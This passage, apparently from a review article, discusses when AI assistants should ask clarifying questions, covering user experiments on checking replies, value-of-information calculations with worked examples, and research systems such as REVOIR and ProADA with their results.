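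People who answered clarifying questions were more likely to accept the assistant's reply, by 15 points when it was correct and 13 points when it was faulty. They were therefore about as good as the other group at telling correct replies from faulty ones. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their replies suited them better. They asked for changes to suit their preferences in 11% of cases, compared with 19% in the other group.

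Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment, two thirds of the replies were faulty. If only one in ten were faulty and acceptance rates stayed the same, people who answered questions would accept about one more faulty reply per 100 replies (5.2 instead of 3.9) and 13 or 14 more correct ones. That would be worthwhile for a request about earbuds, but perhaps not for one about a lease.

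The location of the mistake made a large difference.

| Faulty replies | No questions asked | Mistake on a topic not asked about | Mistake on a topic asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole reply | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the mistake | 38% | 37% | 23% |

Among people who answered questions, all three differences between the topics are significant. On topics the assistant hadn't asked about, they did about as well as people who got no questions. Nearly all the extra faulty replies they accepted were on the topics they had just discussed.

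Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make a topic feel settled, as it often does between people. Alternatively, the paragraph may look right because it contains the option the person chose, whereas the paragraph on the other topic followed a preference picked at random. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could do so by learning people's preferences a week earlier and giving some of them a tailored reply without asking anything that day. Reading time may also have been shorter because people had already considered the options and so needed less time to understand the reply.

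The design also limits how far the results apply. The researchers assembled the replies from paragraphs they had written in advance, so the questions could make a reply suit someone better but couldn't make a mistake less likely. A real assistant might make fewer mistakes after asking questions, and the experiment didn't test whether that would outweigh people checking the replies less. Participants also couldn't continue the conversation, and they didn't have to live with the lock or the apartment.

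Both questions were multiple choice and gave two options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. An open question such as "what do you need the lock for?" might lead people to restate their requirements and then look for them in the reply. It could also make them feel even better understood and check the reply less. Neither question asked about the requirements themselves, so the results don't show what would happen if the assistant asked about the deadline and then missed it.

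The main experiment also tested only one kind of mistake, broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement but only one spotted a factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out. People already check facts so poorly that clarifying questions may not make them much worse at it.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the topics they asked the user about, or prompt users to compare the reply with their requirements. The researchers tested neither suggestion, and users might just say yes to a prompt such as "does this meet your deadline?"

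## When an assistant should switch to structured questioning

Every question takes some of the user's time, and in the smart-lock experiment, answering questions also led people to check the reply less carefully. An assistant therefore has to judge whether an answer will be worth having. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have done this by estimating how much the answer will improve the decision.

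### What a question is worth

The net value of a question is the expected worth of the best decision after the answer, minus the worth of the best decision now, minus the cost of asking:

net value = Σ p(y) × max over a of E[U(a) | y] − max over a of E[U(a)] − c

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and p(y) is the chance of each. U(a) is how well decision a turns out for the user, E is the average over everything the assistant is unsure about, and c is the burden of asking. The first two terms together give the value of information.

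If no possible answer would change the decision, the value of information is zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that asking can still make sense, because the answer may give an assistant permission to act or because asking is polite.

As an invented example, suppose a benefit has two independent conditions, both required, and a person has a 50% chance of meeting each. Applying gains 10 if the person is eligible and loses 12 if not, and each question subtracts 0.5. With no questions, the chance of eligibility is 25%, so applying is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 12 = −6.5. Not applying is worth 0, so it is the better choice.

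If the assistant asks about only one condition, a "no" rules the person out, and a "yes" raises the chance of eligibility to 50%. Applying is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, which is still worse than not applying. The person shouldn't apply whatever the answer, so the question is worth nothing even before counting the effort of asking and answering it. If the assistant asks about both conditions, one person in four is eligible and gains 10, so the two answers together are worth 2.5.

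| Plan | Worth of the decision | Average cost of asking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about one condition | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always ask about both | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ask about the second only after a "yes" | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

An assistant that judges questions one at a time would reject both and tell everyone not to apply. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, first presented in 1991, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) warned about this problem in medical expert systems. By their formula, acting is worthwhile when the chance of success is above the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. Here that threshold is 12/22, or about 55%, and the chance of success after one "yes" is just below it.

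Their remedy is to rank the questions by individual value, then work out the value of asking the top two, the top three and so on. If any group is worth asking, the system asks the top question and recalculates. The problem may not come up often, since they cite a 1968 study in which judging tests one at a time hardly reduced the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

Unreliable answers can cause the same problem. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives an example in which a correct guess gains 1, a wrong one loses 3, and two sources are each right three quarters of the time. Guessing from one source is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as not guessing. But guessing only when both sources agree is worth 9/16 − 3/16 = 6/16. A second question about the same fact can therefore be worthwhile if whatever made the first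 answer wrong doesn't also affect the second.

Krause and Guestrin also prove that finding the best set of questions is computationally intractable, even for fairly simple probability models. Someone writing a benefit form can avoid most of that search because the eligibility rule lists the facts to combine. This seems the best theoretical reason to switch from free conversation to a planned set of questions.

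Branching can also make a set of questions worth asking when it would otherwise be too long. With three such conditions, all the answers together are worth 1.25. Asking all three questions every time subtracts 1.5 from that value, but stopping at the first "no" subtracts only 0.875 on average.

### Assistants that calculate whether to ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that apply the formula one question at a time. The model estimates how likely each possible user need is and simulates answers to several questions. It then asks the question with the highest net value, or stops if no question has a positive net value. The formula was compared with simpler strategies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model was confident. It matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives had been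 tuned for each task.

The method did less well when the penalty for each question was larger. In a guessing game that mixed animals with diseases, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question but trailed by 0.90 points at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored 0. A correct calculation shouldn't do worse on average than asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

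*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system, REVOIR. In the paper's question-answering test, REVOIR keeps five weighted guesses about what the user means, generates five questions, and simulates how the user would answer each question under each guess. It asks the best question only if that seems better than answering immediately. It can also allow for the chance that the user will correct a wrong answer.

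In a second test, REVOIR planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh as many questions. It therefore seems that the calculation mainly reduced the number of questions, while the examples improved the meals.

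Reasoning for longer did not work as well as the calculation. On the question-answering tasks, GPT-5.4-mini with ordinary reasoning asked very few questions at effort settings above low, and its answers improved little.

When users could correct an answer with little effort, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections. This makes sense only if the user can see the mistake. The simulated users always could, because they had the intended meaning to compare the answer with. Dana couldn't, so an assistant that relies on her corrections will ask her too few questions.

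REVOIR also evaluates questions only one step ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call "myopic". In the two-condition example, it could therefore rate neither question as worth asking.

### Training an assistant to use a limited number of questions

Training can get around this limit if the reward depends on the outcome of the whole conversation, because a question then earns credit for what later questions add to it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with requests for images. The researchers started from detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A small model, Qwen3-8B, could ask a simulated user one question for each hidden detail. Its reward was the share of those details that appeared in its final description.

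Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the models couldn't ask anything, the shares were 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. However, each hidden detail counted separately, so the test never required the model to find two facts that matter only together.

The trained model was less good at deciding when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked fewer and recovered fewer details. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any moment, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But when both versions were tested with these impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, while the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

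The researchers then tested the patient-trained model on 76 people, who each tried to reproduce six photographs by writing a request and answering questions for as long as they liked.

| Average per image | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The final images were also closer to the target photographs after training. Participants answered fewer questions but read and wrote more, so the number of questions is a poor measure of effort on its own. They could also look at the target photograph throughout, while someone who wants a picture for a birthday card may have no target in mind.

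### Asking early or late in a long task

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the assistant has already done. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this by removing one piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplying it at a set point in the task. The figures below are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and missing information | Full instructions | Supplied at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
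|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Using online tools, input data | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Repairing code, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Repairing code, input data | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal a tenth of the way through was almost as good as having it from the start, but learning it 30% of the way through lost most of the benefit. Timing mattered less for missing data, presumably because agents can find some of it themselves. An agent should therefore settle the goal before it starts work, but it can look through the files before asking which data to use.

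In the code repairs, even information supplied at the 90% point helped, contrary to the warning in the paper's abstract that clarification after the midpoint does more harm than never asking. The sharp drop for goals also rests on only 18 combinations of task and model.

In the third set of tasks, simulated office work, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could choose when to ask questions, and they asked their first one 43% and 50% of the way through on average. Supplying the goal made no clear difference at any point in these tasks, so the timings don't show that the models asked about goals too late.

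### Signs that favor switching

An assistant can look for features of the situation that make a planned set of questions likely to be worth asking, since estimating every term in the formula for every question is impractical.

One reason to switch to structured questioning is that a rule lists the facts it needs, especially if several conditions must all hold. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 82 benefits and services in New York City in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*. Some facts are needed for many programs, such as age, which affects 53 of them, while others apply to only one. An air-conditioner subsidy has ten separate requirements.

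The ProADA system has GPT-4o turn each set of rules into a short program before the conversation starts. The program starts with an empty record and stops at the first missing fact. A language model asks the user for that fact and stores the answer, then the program runs again. This repeats until the program reaches a decision. ProADA works much like docassemble or Direct File, except that a model writes the rules in code.

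ProADA had an average F1 score of 55.6. GPT-4o reasoning freely asked almost as many questions but averaged 35.7, no better than random guessing. It tended to decide before it had all the facts, and it often asked only about the user when the rules applied to the whole household. But the results differed greatly between two sets of simulated households.

| Model holding the conversation | Typical households, free reasoning | Typical households, ProADA | Varied households, free reasoning | Varied households, ProADA |
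|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1 | 41.9 | 40.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1 | 49.7 | 58.3 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 60.8 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

The typical households followed population statistics. Toles and colleagues chose the varied ones to cover as many ways of qualifying, or failing to qualify, as possible. All three models improved with ProADA on typical households, but only the smallest improved on varied ones. With GPT-4o, ProADA found 39% of the benefits the varied households qualified for, so a set of questions that looks complete can still miss a lot. These models are all old, and a current one would probably write better programs and reason better without them.

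An assistant should also switch to structured questioning when leaving something out could have serious consequences. A question's value is roughly the chance that the answer changes the decision multiplied by how much the change is worth, so a rare danger can justify a question that nearly everyone answers "no" to. In the invented headache example, the baseball-bat question revealed a brain bleed in one person in 4,000. If the question takes five seconds to answer, finding that person takes a total of between five and six hours of patients' time, which is surely worth it.

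An assistant that calculates the value of each question during the conversation could easily miss a rare condition. If it works with five guesses about what is wrong, a condition that affects one patient in 2,000 probably won't be among them, and asking about it will seem worthless. Somebody has to put such questions on a list beforehand. There is little direct evidence that such a list helps, and it comes mainly from the models that failed to ask a vomiting patient about diabetes.

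Prepared questions are also more valuable when the user is reticent. If a fact would come up in open conversation with probability v, the expected benefit of asking about it is 1 − v times the value of knowing it. Suppose that value is 5 and the burden of asking is 1. The net value of asking is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for a talkative user who mentions such facts 90% of the time, and 4 − 1 = 3 for one who mentions them 20% of the time.

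Switching to structured questions for a reticent user assumes that the user will answer when asked. In the psychiatric benchmark, guarded, terse patients often didn't answer the first time, and the fixed form never returned to the topics they had left unanswered. A list of topics that the assistant keeps working through therefore suits a reticent user better than a form that covers each topic once.

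### Signs against switching

The formula requires a value for each possible outcome, and a person who hasn't decided what they want can't supply those values. They will answer if asked to choose between fixed options, but the wording may have created the preference. This problem didn't arise in the tests of value of information described here, because Dong's travelers, Nguyen-Hien's diners and Pranav's participants all had a fixed target before the first question.

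When a user's goals are still unformed, an assistant has more reason to avoid ready-made answers than ready-made topics, because category names helped people think of objectives they had missed. The assistant could therefore keep a few broad headings in mind, such as Carla's safety, her children and the cost of moving, and let her say what matters under each.

A planned set of questions is less suitable for unusual situations because its author may not have foreseen the fact that matters. The results for varied households seem to support this, but they could also reflect the share of people who qualify. ProADA made GPT-4o stricter, which helps most where few people qualify, and only about 16% of the answers for typical households should have been "eligible", compared with 48% for varied ones.

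The system's individual failures are more convincing evidence. It could not recover when a user answered "I don't know", because it stuck to the plan in its generated code. It and the other systems also overlooked less common family situations, such as children who live with their parents but aren't their dependents for tax purposes. An assistant should probably leave the script and ask the person to explain when an answer doesn't fit.

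When little is at stake, even well-chosen questions aren't worth the interruption. If every gain and loss in the two-condition example were a tenth as large, the two answers would be worth 0.25, but asking for them would still subtract 0.75. For a birthday poem or a list of film titles, the assistant should usually make an attempt and let the user correct it.

The assistant has to judge the stakes from the subject, though, not from how casually the user writes. The message about throwing up and "maybe food poisoning" sounded minor. When a request involves health, legal deadlines or money the user can't get back, a couple of fixed questions are reasonable even if the request looks trivial.

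### A mixed design

Many requests have signs on both sides. Carla's eligibility for legal aid depends on a known list of facts, but her situation is unusual and she may not have decided whether she wants to stay. An assistant could handle such a request in three parts:

1. **Open start.** It lets her describe the problem in her own words and asks what she hopes will happen.
2. **Structured check for gaps.** It records what she has said, compares it with the list of required facts and red flags, and asks only about what is missing. If an answer doesn't fit the list, it goes back to open questions.
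3. **Open confirmation.** It shows her what it has recorded and asks what is wrong or missing, instead of asking whether the summary is right.

Pranav's experiment with real people comes closest to testing the open start. Participants wrote a request freely, with a median of 74 words, and then answered questions about what they had left out. They did this both before and after the model's training, so the experiment compares two sets of questions that each followed an open start and doesn't measure what the open start adds. The assistant also didn't ask what the picture was for.

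The check for gaps has the most evidence behind it. ProADA, the map of website features and the adaptive psychiatric interviewer all tracked missing facts and did better on average than their main alternatives, though mostly with simulated users. ProADA began with an empty record, so Toles and colleagues didn't test whether a model can fill in the record from someone's own account without adding facts. If the model recorded a fact wrongly, the assistant wouldn't ask about it.

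The case for open confirmation is indirect. People in the web survey readily approved categories that human coders disputed, so a "yes" is weak evidence that the assistant has understood. Asking "what have I got wrong?" doesn't invite a "yes", but people who haven't noticed a gap may answer "nothing" just as readily. Nguyen-Hien's simulated users did correct mistakes, but they knew exactly what they had meant. Carla would be much more likely to notice that the assistant had filed her case under pets than that it had never asked about her former partner, so the check for gaps has to catch that omission before she sees the summary.
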